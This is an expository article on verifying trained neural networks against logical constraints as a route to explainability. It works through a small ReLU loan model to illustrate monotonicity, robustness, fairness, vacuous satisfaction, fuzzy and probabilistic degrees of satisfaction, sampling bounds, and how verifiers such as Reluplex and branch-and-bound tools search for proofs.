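# Verifying trained predictive models against logical constraints as an explainability method

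## Trained models, logical constraints and explanations

A predictive model is a function, learned from data, that maps an input to a class, a score or a number. Verifying such a model against a logical constraint means writing a precise statement about its behaviour after training and determining whether the statement is true. Engineers do this mainly for safety, for instance to make sure that a collision-avoidance system will never report "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is close and on a collision course. Some researchers in neurosymbolic AI, the field that joins neural networks to explicit logical rules, also propose verification as a way to understand what a model has learned.

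A loan model makes a convenient example. Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, asks whether anyone can guarantee approval for an applicant who differs from an approved applicant only by a higher income. Most people would expect so, but ordinary training does not ensure it. Good accuracy on test data leaves the matter open too, because the test data may hold no two applicants who differ in just this way. The question is exact enough to write as a formula. For a model whose only inputs are income and debt, it reads:

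*for all applicants x and y: if approve(x) and income(y) > income(x) and debt(y) = debt(x), then approve(y)*

Suppose the bank uses a very small neural network, with both inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, which computes

*score = ReLU(income − debt) + 2·ReLU(income + debt − 1)*

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. The bank approves anyone who scores 0.5 or more. An applicant with income 0.8 and debt 0.2 scores 0.6 + 0 = 0.6, and one with income 0.9 and the same debt scores 0.7 + 2·0.1 = 0.9, so the bank approves both. One pair of applicants doesn't prove that the constraint always holds. But a higher income raises both quantities in brackets, ReLU never falls when its input rises, and the score adds the two results with positive weights. The score therefore cannot fall as income rises, so the constraint holds for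 every possible pair of applicants, including the infinitely many that no dataset contains.

The model does not, however, satisfy a similar constraint on debt. An approved applicant who owed less should presumably still get the loan. Yet an applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.7 scores 2·0.3 = 0.6 and gets it, while one with the same income and a debt of only 0.2 scores 0.4 and does not. This one counterexample is enough to refute the constraint, because the constraint covers all applicants. The failure occurs because the second term rises with debt as well as with income. A loan officer could study approval rates for a long time without noticing this problem.

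### Models as functions, constraints as formulas

Larger networks consist of the same parts. A layer is a row of nodes, and each node takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, usually adds a constant, and applies an activation function such as ReLU. The loan network has one hidden layer of two nodes, plus an output node that adds their results. The aircraft networks that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined in *Reluplex* have eight layers and 300 ReLU nodes each. Training sets the weights, and the trained network is an ordinary mathematical function from one list of numbers to another. Albarghouthi (2021) bases his whole treatment in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* on that fact. Because the function is fixed, a question about "every input" has a definite answer. The answer applies only to that set of weights, so someone has to check again if the bank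 retrains its model.

The basic unit of a logical constraint is the predicate, a property that is true or false of a thing, such as approve(x). The connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if-then" (→) combine smaller statements into larger ones. Propositional logic uses these connectives, and first-order logic adds variables and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) gives the example ∀x (Shark(x) → Fish(x)) for an image classifier, which means that the network must label a picture a fish if it labels it a shark. The formula constrains only the labels, so if the network mistakes a dolphin for a shark, the formula stays true as long as the network also labels the dolphin a fish.

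"If-then" needs some care. Amel (2019), in *From Shallow to Deep Interactions Between Knowledge Representation, Reasoning and Machine Learning*, points out that a rule "if A then B" sorts cases into examples, where both A and B hold, counterexamples, where A holds without B, and cases to which the rule is irrelevant because A is false. Classical logic has only two truth values and counts the irrelevant cases as satisfied. A network that never outputs "shark" thus satisfies the shark constraint perfectly. (Fuzzy logic, common in neurosymbolic work, replaces true and false with a degree between 0 and 1.)

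No formula captures everything people want from an image classifier. Albarghouthi contrasts such a network with a program that computes factorials. A mathematician can define the program's correct output exactly and prove that the program produces it, but nobody can define recognising a cat that precisely. People can still write down partial requirements, for example that a slight change in brightness should not alter the label, or that a robot should not turn right when there is an obstacle on its right. Albarghouthi is among those who think that finding good requirements is harder than verifying them.

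A hybrid system contains explicit rules of its own. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, define neurosymbolic AI as a family of methods that combine symbolic and neural techniques to learn from data and reason logically. These methods vary widely. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a neural network guides a symbolic search. In abductive learning, one of the approaches that *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) introduces, a network predicts concepts, and symbolic knowledge then turns those concepts into the final prediction. A constraint on such a system can refer directly to symbols it already uses. An ordinary network has no node labelled "striped", so anyone writing a constraint about stripes must first find something inside the network that represents them.

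### Where logic meets a model

A developer can use the shark rule during training by adding a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, whenever the network outputs "shark" without "fish". This makes the network more likely to follow the rule but doesn't guarantee it, because training trades the penalty off against ordinary errors on the data. *Logic and Neural Networks* (Belle, Benedikt and colleagues, 2025), a seminar report, describes the lack of a guarantee as an important open problem.

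Building the rule into the architecture is stricter. For instance, a final layer might set the score for "fish" to at least the score for "shark". If both labels had the same cut-off, no image could then break the rule. The general idea dates back at least to KBANN, a 1989 system described by Giunchiglia and colleagues. KBANN turned a set of rules into a network, with supporting facts as input nodes, intermediate conclusions as hidden nodes and final conclusions as output nodes.

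Verification checks a trained network without changing it, so whatever the developer learns is about the model that the bank, hospital or airline actually has. For example, the developer can ask whether any image makes the network predict "shark" without "fish". They can answer by proving a result for every input in some region or by checking a finite set of examples.

Rule extraction also starts from a trained network, but without a formula to check. An algorithm searches for rules that describe the network, which may or may not include "every shark is a fish". KBCNN, a 1993 extension of KBANN, could map a network back to a set of learned rules. Extraction seems a more direct way to explain a network, since it can find rules that nobody thought to ask about, but it can produce too many of them to be easily understood. *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020) presents extraction as a major ingredient of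 explainability, yet acknowledges that a large knowledge base may be no more explainable than a large neural network. A verification query answers a single question, so its result is easy to read, but someone has to think of the question first.

### What counts as an explanation

Researchers have no agreed definition of explainability. In *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, Michel-Delétie and Sarker (2024) reviewed neurosymbolic papers from 2021 and 2022 and defined it broadly as the extent to which users can understand a system's operations, including the mechanisms or reasoning behind its predictions. They treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms because so many papers do. Other researchers separate the two. In one scheme that Scaraggi and colleagues summarise, interpretability is how easily a person can understand a model's behaviour, while explainability is the capacity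 to justify its outputs.

In *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding*, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021) propose a much more demanding view of explainable AI, as the alignment of a model's behaviour with human values through understanding and revising the model. This seems to treat repairing a model as part of understanding it. The two are worth separating, because an auditor can understand exactly why a loan model is unfair and have no power to change it.

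Researchers agree more on how to sort explanations. A local explanation covers a single decision or a few similar ones, such as why a bank declined a particular applicant. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Some models, such as small decision trees, have explanation built in because their inner workings are simple enough to follow. For other models, people add an explanation after the fact. This lets them keep a high-performing network, but the explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect how the system really works. Michel-Delétie and Sarker cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues against after-the-fact explanations for this reason, and other researchers who would keep them and warn users of their limits. They also cite evidence that explanations can make people more accepting of a system even when the explanations are not particularly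 useful.

Verification is an after-the-fact method. A "for all" constraint over the whole input range is global, and a constraint about small changes to one applicant's file is local. Verification is more faithful than many after-the-fact methods, which fit a simpler model to the original and describe that instead. A proof about the loan network uses the network's own weights, so it cannot misdescribe the behaviour it covers. But that behaviour is usually a relation between inputs and outputs. The properties that Albarghouthi formalises leave out the internals, or "how it comes up with the answer", which an explanation should include under the broad definition above.

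### From proofs about programs to questions about networks

Albarghouthi traces both neural networks and program verification to Alan Turing. In 1948 Turing described "unorganized machines", a simple form of neural network, and in 1949 he proved that a routine for computing factorials always stops with the right result. For decades the two subjects had almost nothing to do with each other. In 2017, Katz and colleagues wrote that dedicated verification tools handled only very small networks, such as ones with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Their own algorithm, Reluplex, worked on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Among other properties, they proved that a "clear of conflict" advisory always appears when the other aircraft is far enough away.

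*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which scan an image patch by patch. Scale is still the main obstacle. Belle and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing approaches did not scale to the very deep networks in common use. Participants in their seminar also complained that the field focused on a narrow set of properties whose practical relevance was uncertain.

Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2017), in *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, describe a neurosymbolic cycle in which a developer translates background knowledge into a network, trains the network on examples, runs it, and extracts symbolic knowledge from it. They say the extraction step provides explanation. Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, keep the same outline and emphasize that learning can change a rule when data contradict it.

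Darwiche argued in 2020 that trained models had given logic a new role in AI. Logic had traditionally been used to reason about the real world, and the new role was "reasoning about what was learned". His argument rests on the observation that a classifier with discrete inputs and outputs implements a discrete decision function, even if it computes with probabilities or weights. A logical circuit can reproduce that function exactly, so questions that are hard to answer from the classifier's numbers can be treated as questions about the circuit.

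A year later Wagner and d'Avila Garcez used logical queries as explanations. With a first-order formula and fuzzy truth values, they tested whether an image network classed striped, horse-like animals as zebras. It largely did, and it also classed the quagga, an extinct animal with brown stripes, as a zebra. For a user who disliked that result, they added a rule that zebras must be black and white and retrained the network until it mostly complied. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024) restate this cycle of querying and retraining with a fairness query, which requires that people in the same risk category get the same outcome whichever group they belong to. They argue that such queries should be written in formal logic because natural language is too ambiguous.

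Not everyone who verifies models would call the result an explanation. Belle and colleagues observe that constraints have traditionally been used for safety, and that using them to explain the inside of a network is recent. Darwiche lists the higher-income question among properties to prove, separately from the question of why the bank declined a particular person. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez hold that a verified constraint does explain the model, because it describes the model's behaviour across all the available data in concepts that people already use. A sceptic can reply that a model that approves every applicant also satisfies the higher-income constraint, so knowing that the constraint holds doesn't tell us how the bank's network reaches its decisions. A narrower answer is that only certain kinds of constraint explain a model, above all those that specify a few features of an applicant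 that guarantee the decision whatever the other features are.

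## What a constraint says about a model and when the model satisfies it

Whether a verified constraint can explain a model depends partly on what the constraint is about. The shark rule concerns only labels, and the higher-income rule compares two applicants, but neither refers to anything inside the network. Whether the constraint explains the model also depends on what people mean by "satisfied". One researcher may report that a model satisfies a constraint after proving it for every possible input, and another may report the same after measuring a score of 0.97 on a test set.

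### Kinds of constraint

The simplest constraints concern a single input and the model's output for it. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the general form:

*for all x: if P(x), then Q(f(x))*

Here f is the model, P is a condition on the input and Q is a condition on the output. The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software that Katz and colleagues examined wrote nine properties for its networks. In one of them, P is that the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, and Q is that the advice is anything except "clear of conflict". In practice P becomes a range for each of the five measurements that the network receives. A bank could write a constraint of the same form for its loan network:

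*for all x: if income(x) ≤ 0.3 and debt(x) ≥ 0.8, then decline(x)*

Other constraints compare the outputs for two inputs, so it takes a pair of inputs to refute them. The higher-income rule is an example of monotonicity. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, defines this over a stated set of inputs A, which for income gives:

*for all x and y in A: if y differs from x only by a higher income, then score(x) ≤ score(y)*

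Wurm notes that regulation imposes such constraints in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) adds that monotonicity is also useful for explanation, because it helps a lender justify a decision by saying "she gets a larger loan because she has got a higher income". The paper also mentions a stronger version, in which a higher income must help even if other features change. The loan network satisfies Wurm's version but not the stronger one. It outputs 0.6 for an applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.7, who gets the loan, but only 0.35 for one with income 0.65 and debt 0.3, who doesn't. The lender can therefore rely on this justification only when comparing applicants with equal debts.

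Robustness means that a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output. Around a particular input x₀, Cordeiro and colleagues write it as

*for all x: if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ*

where the bars measure distance and ε and δ are small numbers. For a classifier, the conclusion is often just that the decision stays the same. Take the applicant with income 0.8 and debt 0.2, who scores 0.6. If both figures can be wrong by up to 0.05, the score never falls below 0.5 and the approval stands. If they can be wrong by 0.06, the true figures might be 0.74 and 0.26, which score 0.48.

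Requiring this around every applicant would be too strict, because the loan network's score changes gradually and some nearly identical applicants must fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) therefore requires similar inputs to share a label only when the network is highly confident about one of them. The loan network does well by this standard, since changing income and debt by at most 0.01 each moves its score by at most 0.04. Everyone who scores at least 0.54, or less than 0.46, therefore keeps the same decision.

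Individual fairness also compares two inputs. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a version for loans that amounts to this, where R is again a stated set of inputs:

*for all x and y in R: if x and y agree on every non-sensitive feature, then decision(x) = decision(y)*

The loan network satisfies this constraint for sex and ethnicity because it receives neither as input, although incomes and debts may well differ between groups. Wurm discusses a stricter version, in which the whole output, not just the decision, must be independent of the sensitive feature. He considers this the wrong requirement for a trained model, because the network will violate it if the sensitive feature correlates with anything in the training data, typically by a margin too small to matter.

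A constraint can also relate several outputs of one prediction. "Every shark is a fish" is of this type, and Giunchiglia and colleagues pair it with an exclusion:

*for all x: if Shark(x), then not Trout(x)*

Such constraints rule out certain combinations of outputs, whatever the input. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three networks that report on a burglary, an earthquake and an alarm from video and seismic data. The constraint is that the alarm is on exactly when there is a burglary or an earthquake. If all three networks output "no" during a burglary, they still fully satisfy it.

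Finally, some constraints refer to concepts inside the network. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, wanted to check that a pedestrian detector treats heads and limbs as belonging to people:

*for all pixels p: if BodyPart(p), then there is a pixel q close to p with Person(q)*

The detector has an output for "person" but none for "arm", so concept probes, small classifiers trained for the purpose, detect arms from its internal activations. This constraint connects something the network represents internally to its final prediction, which makes it a more promising kind of explanation than a relation between inputs and outputs. But whether the constraint holds depends on the probes as well as the detector.

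Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification queries, suited only the simplest of these constraints. Cordeiro and colleagues complained that users could not write constraints on hidden nodes in it and needed special tools to write general comparisons of two inputs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) adds access to hidden layers and lets one query apply a network several times.

### True for every input, or for most inputs

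In the strictest sense, a model satisfies a constraint if the constraint is true for every input in a stated region. For example, a constraint might require the loan network to decline every applicant with income of at most 0.3 and debt of at least 0.8. These applicants' debt always exceeds their income, so the first term of the score is 0 and only 2·ReLU(income + debt − 1) remains. This reaches the cut-off of 0.5 when income and debt add up to 1.25. An applicant with income 0.3 and debt 1.0, the largest debt on the scale, scores 0.6, so the network approves the loan and violates the constraint. The network does satisfy a slightly weaker constraint, with the same debt condition but income below 0.25, because these applicants' income and debt always add up to less than 1.25.

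A second sense of "satisfied" allows some violations and measures how often they occur. This requires a distribution, which is an assumption about how common each kind of input is. Suppose that incomes and debts are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that areas on a graph of income against debt are probabilities. The constraint applies to a rectangle with area 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The network violates it in a triangle in one corner, with area ½ × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00125. Dividing the triangle's area by the rectangle's gives a violation rate of 1/48, or about 2.1% of the cases the constraint covers.

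The same constraint, however, is true for 99.875% of all applicants, because 94% of them earn too much or owe too little for it to apply, and irrelevant cases count as satisfied. Both percentages are correct, but the one over relevant cases is much more informative, because the other would be at least 94% even if the bank approved everyone in the rectangle.

The rate also depends heavily on the distribution. If every low-income applicant with a large debt owed the maximum, the bank would wrongly approve one in six of them instead of one in 48.

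### What a clean sample licenses

Developers usually can't compute these areas, so they estimate the violation rate from a sample, which can easily miss the problem. If a developer draws 100 relevant applicants at random, the chance that the sample contains no violations is (47/48)¹⁰⁰, or about 12%.

A clean sample still puts a limit on the violation rate. If the true rate is p, then n independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Rates that would make a clean sample very unlikely can be ruled out. Allowing a 5% chance of error, this gives

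*p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n*

For 100 clean draws the limit is about 2.95%, which is consistent with the true rate of 2.1%. The 95% confidence means that a developer who uses this method will set the limit too low at most one time in 20. For n clean draws and another error level α, the limit is 1 − α^(1/n), or roughly ln(1/α)/n. To have a 95% chance of catching the loan network's error at least once, the developer would need 143 relevant applicants. To bring the limit down to one in a million, they would need about three million clean draws. Even then they would not have shown that the rate is zero, and an applicant who knew about the triangle could still exploit it.

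Only relevant cases count towards n. A developer who samples 100 applicants from the whole population can expect about six with a low income and a large debt. The sample has an 88% chance of containing no violation, but six cases without a violation only limit the violation rate to at most 39%.

The draws must also be independent and come from the population that the developer cares about. Independence is easy to get wrong when constraints apply to pairs of inputs, because 100 applicants form 4,950 pairs but are only 100 independent draws. The limit also no longer holds if the developer chooses which constraints to report after seeing the results. If a developer tries 20 constraints, each with a violation rate of 3%, on 100 relevant cases each, about one of them will probably show no violations by luck, and the developer could report only that one.

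### Vacuous satisfaction

If the sample contains no relevant cases, the formula gives a limit of 100%, so the sample gives no information about the violation rate. Yet the constraint is true of the whole sample. This is called vacuous satisfaction, where "if A then B" holds only because A never, or hardly ever, occurs. It can happen with proofs too. The loan network's highest possible score is 2, so we can prove both that the bank declines everyone who scores above 2.5 and that it approves them.

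Engineers who verify hardware and software have known about this for decades. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Beatty and Bryant gave the first formal definition in 1994, calling it "antecedent failure". *LASA* (2025), a paper on verifying chips, gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which is true of any system in which nobody sends a request. Later researchers widened the definition to cover any formula with a part that doesn't affect whether the formula holds. The wider definition also covers the model that approves every applicant. Pairs of applicants with different incomes are common, but the model would satisfy the higher-income rule even without the rule's condition on income. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that commercial verification tools now check for vacuity as a standard step, since a passing result is of little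 use if it might be vacuous.

Neural networks can learn to satisfy constraints vacuously. In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed the labels from the training images of handwritten 6s and supplied the rule that if the network reads an image as a 9 after a half turn, the image is a 6. With earlier training methods, the network tended to satisfy this rule by no longer reading any turned image as a 9, even when the image was a 6. A developer who checked the rule would find few violations or none, and might wrongly conclude that the network had learned how the two digits are related.

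One remedy is to run a second query to check whether the "if" part can ever be true. For the loan constraint, the answer is obvious. For the shark rule, someone has to find an image that the network labels as a shark. That test is probably too weak on its own, because the network may give that label to some meaningless pattern of pixels. It seems better to count how often the "if" part is true on realistic data and report that number next to the result.

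### The domain

With realistic data, it is not obvious which inputs a constraint should cover. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that it should cover only inputs the network will meet in operation, since there is no reason to require specific behaviour elsewhere. Usually nobody can define this set precisely, so the most common substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples.

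For the loan network, whether a constraint holds depends on the domain. If the bank turns away everyone with a debt above 0.9 before the model sees them, the original constraint is true, because the highest score left in the rectangle is 0.4. The weaker constraint about incomes below 0.25 depends on the debt scale ending at 1. If a new customer owes more than anyone in the data the bank used for scaling, their debt might come out as 1.1. With an income of 0.2, they would score 0.6 and get the loan. The proof is still correct, because this customer is outside its domain.

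Words such as "global" refer to different sets of inputs in different papers, so a result is clear only if it is reported with the region it covers. In *Correct-By-Construction* (2025), global fairness covers the entire input space, while local fairness often covers regions around given inputs. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) describes a scheme in which a "global" constraint covers the inputs close to one particular input, as opposed to those in the training set.

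### Satisfaction as a degree

In fuzzy logic, a constraint is satisfied to a degree between 0 and 1. If an image network outputs 0.9 for "shark" and 0.6 for "fish", these numbers are taken as the degrees to which the two statements are true, and the degree for "if shark, then fish" is calculated from them. There are several ways to calculate it, and they give different results.

They start from different versions of "and". For two statements with degrees a and b, Gödel logic takes the smaller degree, product logic multiplies them, and Łukasiewicz logic uses max(0, a + b − 1). van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, describe two general ways to get from there to "if". A strong implication treats "if A then C" as "not A, or C". A residuated implication is the highest degree that, combined with A by "and", does not exceed the degree of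 C. In classical logic the two are the same, but in fuzzy logic they usually differ:

| "If A then C" | Formula | A = 0.9, C = 0.6 | A = 0.1, C = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz (both versions) | min(1, 1 − a + c) | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Product, residuated | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Product, strong | 1 − a + a·c | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Gödel, residuated | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 0.60 | 0.04 |
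| Gödel, strong | max(1 − a, c) | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The results lie between 0.60 and 0.70 when the network's degree for "shark" is high, but range from 0.04 to 0.94 when it is close to zero. The strong versions give high scores in the second case because the condition is mostly false, so the constraint is, to a large degree, vacuously satisfied. The residuated versions of product and Gödel logic avoid that in this case, but Schwalbe and colleagues warn that they are unstable when both degrees are small. Under the Gödel version, with "shark" at 0.10, raising "fish" from 0.09 to 0.10 lifts the result from 0.09 to 1.

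"For all" has several versions as well. One is the minimum, which takes the degree of the worst case, so that one complete violation brings the result to 0. The mean is much more lenient, and a constraint that holds completely for 99 images and fails completely for one gets 0.99. Badreddine, Serafini and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, use a family of measures between the two:

*1 − ((1/n) · Σ (1 − aᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)*

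Here aᵢ is the degree for case i. With p = 1 this is the mean, and as p grows it approaches the minimum. For the 100 images, p = 2 gives 0.90 and p = 10 gives 0.37. Badreddine and colleagues say that "for all" means "for some" when p is low and may mean "for most" when p is higher.

Averaging an "if-then" formula over all cases gives a high degree whenever few are relevant, as it did for the loan network. Schwalbe and colleagues point out this problem and recommend averaging over only the relevant cases. Logic Tensor Networks offers the same option as a "guarded" quantifier. For the loan constraint, which each applicant either satisfies or violates, selecting the relevant cases first lowers the mean from 0.99875 to 0.979, and the degree with p = 2 from 0.965 to 0.856. Under the minimum, the degree is 0 either way. Selection does not help when no cases are relevant, because "for all" then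 returns 1 by convention.

So a satisfaction degree means little unless it is reported with the operators and the selection of cases. Researchers may choose operators for reasons other than what the resulting degree means. Van Krieken and colleagues compared them by how well networks train with them, and got the largest improvement from non-standard combinations that no longer obey the usual laws of logic. The cut-off for counting a formula as true is another choice. When Badreddine and colleagues define which conclusions follow from a set of formulas, they count a formula as true if its degree is at least some q between ½ and 1. With q = 0.95 and a plain mean over all applicants, the loan constraint would count as true despite the counterexample.

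### Satisfaction as a probability

A degree of 0.7 is different from a 70% chance that the constraint holds, because probability follows different rules. Derkinderen and colleagues calculate the probability of a formula by listing every combination of true and false for its parts and adding up the probabilities of those that make the formula true. Suppose one network gives a burglary a probability of 0.3 and another gives an earthquake 0.2. "Burglary or earthquake" is true in three of the four combinations, with a total probability of 0.06 + 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.44. Multiplying the networks' probabilities to get these three numbers assumes that the two events are independent given the networks' data.

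Product fuzzy logic also gives 0.44 here, but it can differ from probability when a statement occurs twice. "There is a burglary or there is no burglary" has probability 1, but product logic gives it 0.3 + 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.79. However, Badreddine and colleagues note that fuzzy logic takes less computation, because it calculates a degree from its parts instead of adding up combinations.

Assuming independence, with "shark" at 0.9 and "fish" at 0.6, the probability of "if shark, then fish" is 0.64, the same as the strong product version. But independence is a poor assumption for these two labels. Without it, the probability could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.70, which is also the full range of the table's first column of results.

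This probability describes how uncertain the network is about one image, whereas a violation rate describes how often definite predictions break the constraint across many images. The loan network decides every case definitely, so the probability for any applicant is 0 or 1. For networks that output probabilities, the result is only as reliable as their calibration. A network is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the statements to which it gives 0.9 are true. Schwalbe and colleagues calibrate their concept probes for this reason.

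Vacuous satisfaction also affects probabilities. If a network assigns a 1% probability to "shark" for an image, then "if shark, then fish" has a probability of at least 99%, whatever the network has learned about fish. The conditional probability of "fish" given "shark" avoids this because it counts only the combinations that include a shark. If "fish" is also true in only half of that 1%, the conditional probability is 50%, while the "if-then" formula still has a probability of 99.5%.

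## Proving a constraint for every input

Even three million random samples without a violation cannot rule out a rare one, but a proof can. Nearly every tool that produces such proofs looks for a counterexample. The search covers every input in the stated region, so if it finds none, the constraint holds throughout that region.

### Turning a constraint into a search

A constraint of the form "for all x: if P(x), then Q(f(x))" is false exactly when some input makes P true and Q false. A verifier, the program that looks for the proof, therefore starts from the negated constraint:

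*is there an x such that P(x) and not Q(f(x))?*

Cordeiro and colleagues point out that users of the original VNN-LIB had to do this negation by hand. The verifier also needs the model as a set of formulas. For the loan network, with i for income and d for debt, these are:

*a = i − d*

*b = i + d − 1*

*score = ReLU(a) + 2·ReLU(b)*

Everything here is linear except ReLU, and each ReLU node is either "off" and outputs 0 or "on" and outputs its input. Once the verifier has picked one state for every node, the whole network is linear, and linear programming quickly finds its highest score in a region.

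The earlier constraint requires the bank to decline everyone with an income of at most 0.3 and a debt of at least 0.8. The verifier adds i ≤ 0.3, d ≥ 0.8 and score ≥ 0.5 to the formulas and searches for numbers that satisfy them all. The known counterexample, an income of 0.3 and a debt of 1.0, is one solution.

The search can end in three ways. The verifier may show that no solution exists, which proves the constraint. It may find a counterexample. Or it may stop without an answer, usually because it has run out of time. Tool papers call a proof "unsat" and a counterexample "sat", which is confusing at first because "sat" means the model violates the constraint.

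A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches either a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists Reluplex and its successor Marabou as complete, and DeepPoly, which calculates bounds on a network's output, as sound but incomplete.

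### Two proofs about the loan network

The simplest sound method is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take. Suppose the bank must decline everyone with an income of at most 0.2 and a debt of at least 0.8. For these applicants, income minus debt lies between −1 and −0.6, so the first ReLU outputs 0. Income plus debt minus 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the second ReLU outputs at most 0.2. The score is therefore at most 0 + 2·0.2 = 0.4, below the cut-off of 0.5, so the constraint holds for all of them.

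The same method is inconclusive for applicants whose income and debt both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Each ReLU can output up to 0.2, so interval arithmetic allows a score of 0.2 + 2·0.2 = 0.6. But the first ReLU reaches 0.2 only when the debt is 0.4, and the second only when the debt is 0.6. No applicant can have both debts, but interval arithmetic includes this impossible case because it bounds each ReLU separately.

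Interval arithmetic also gives a bound of 0.6 for incomes of at most 0.3 and debts of at least 0.8, and an applicant in that range can actually score 0.6. A bound above the cut-off may therefore reflect a violation or just a loose estimate, and the verifier has to run further checks to determine which.

One way to look further is to split on the two ReLU nodes. That gives four cases, each with a linear score:

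| First node | Second node | Score | Highest score in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 |
| off | on | 2i + 2d − 2 | 0.4 |
| on | off | i − d | 0.2 |
| on | on | 3i + d − 2 | 0.4 |

Every applicant in the region falls under at least one of these cases, and no case allows a score of 0.5. The bank therefore declines all of these applicants.

A verifier can also split the inputs. If it divides the debts into the ranges 0.4 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.55 to 0.6, plain intervals give maximum scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.45, which again proves the constraint. This works well for a model with two or five inputs, but an image has thousands of pixels to split. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLU nodes on larger networks.

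### Why the search can take so long

Two ReLU nodes give up to four cases, and n nodes give up to 2ⁿ. A collision-avoidance network with 300 nodes could have about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers rarely need to check all of them, because many nodes cannot change state within the region, like the first node in the interval proof above. But no known method avoids exponential growth on every network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) states that verifying neural networks is NP-hard.

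Verifying ReLU networks is hard in general because they can encode logic puzzles. In the standard puzzle, 3-SAT, each letter must be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. One clause might be "A or B or not C". With true as 1 and false as 0, ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. If a network adds up one such node per clause, the total is 0 exactly when all the clauses hold. A few more nodes can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast, and nobody knows how to do that.

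NP-hardness concerns the worst case, however. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four verifiers settled all 100 randomly generated puzzles of this kind, which had up to 100 letters each.

### Solvers, bounds and branching

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a logical search over the on/off choices with a linear solver that checks whether the choices made so far are consistent. If they aren't, the solver can record the reason and skip every other combination that contains the same contradiction. Reluplex is an SMT solver that extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It splits a node into two cases only when necessary.

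A mixed-integer solver instead turns each on/off choice into a variable t that must be 0 or 1. If the input a of a node lies between −0.2 and 0.2, four inequalities describe its output h exactly:

*h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ 0.2·t, h ≤ a + 0.2·(1 − t)*

With t = 1 they force h = a, and with t = 0 they force h = 0. The 0.2 in the last two comes from the range of a, so the verifier has to calculate bounds on a before it can write the problem down. Tighter bounds make the problem easier to solve.

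The strongest current tools put most of their effort into the bounds. They replace plain intervals with straight lines. While a lies between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(a) is never more than 0.5a + 0.1, the line that joins the two ends of its graph. The same is true of b. For the applicants with incomes and debts between 0.4 and 0.6, adding these up gives

*score ≤ 0.5(i − d) + 0.1 + (i + d − 1) + 0.2 = 1.5i + 0.5d − 0.7*

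Here part of the debt cancels out, which could not happen with interval arithmetic. The upper bound falls from 0.6 to 0.5, which is still not below the cut-off. With this tighter bound, the proof needs only one split, giving two cases instead of four. If the first node is off, the score is 2·ReLU(b), which is at most 0.4. If it is on, ReLU(a) is exactly i − d and the bound becomes 2i − 0.8, which is also at most 0.4.

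Combining bounds with splitting in this way is called branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, also adjusts the slopes of its lines to get the tightest bound it can, and runs the calculation on graphics processors. Other tools, including PyRAT and the Munich tool CORA, carry geometric shapes through the layers and split when the shapes are too coarse.

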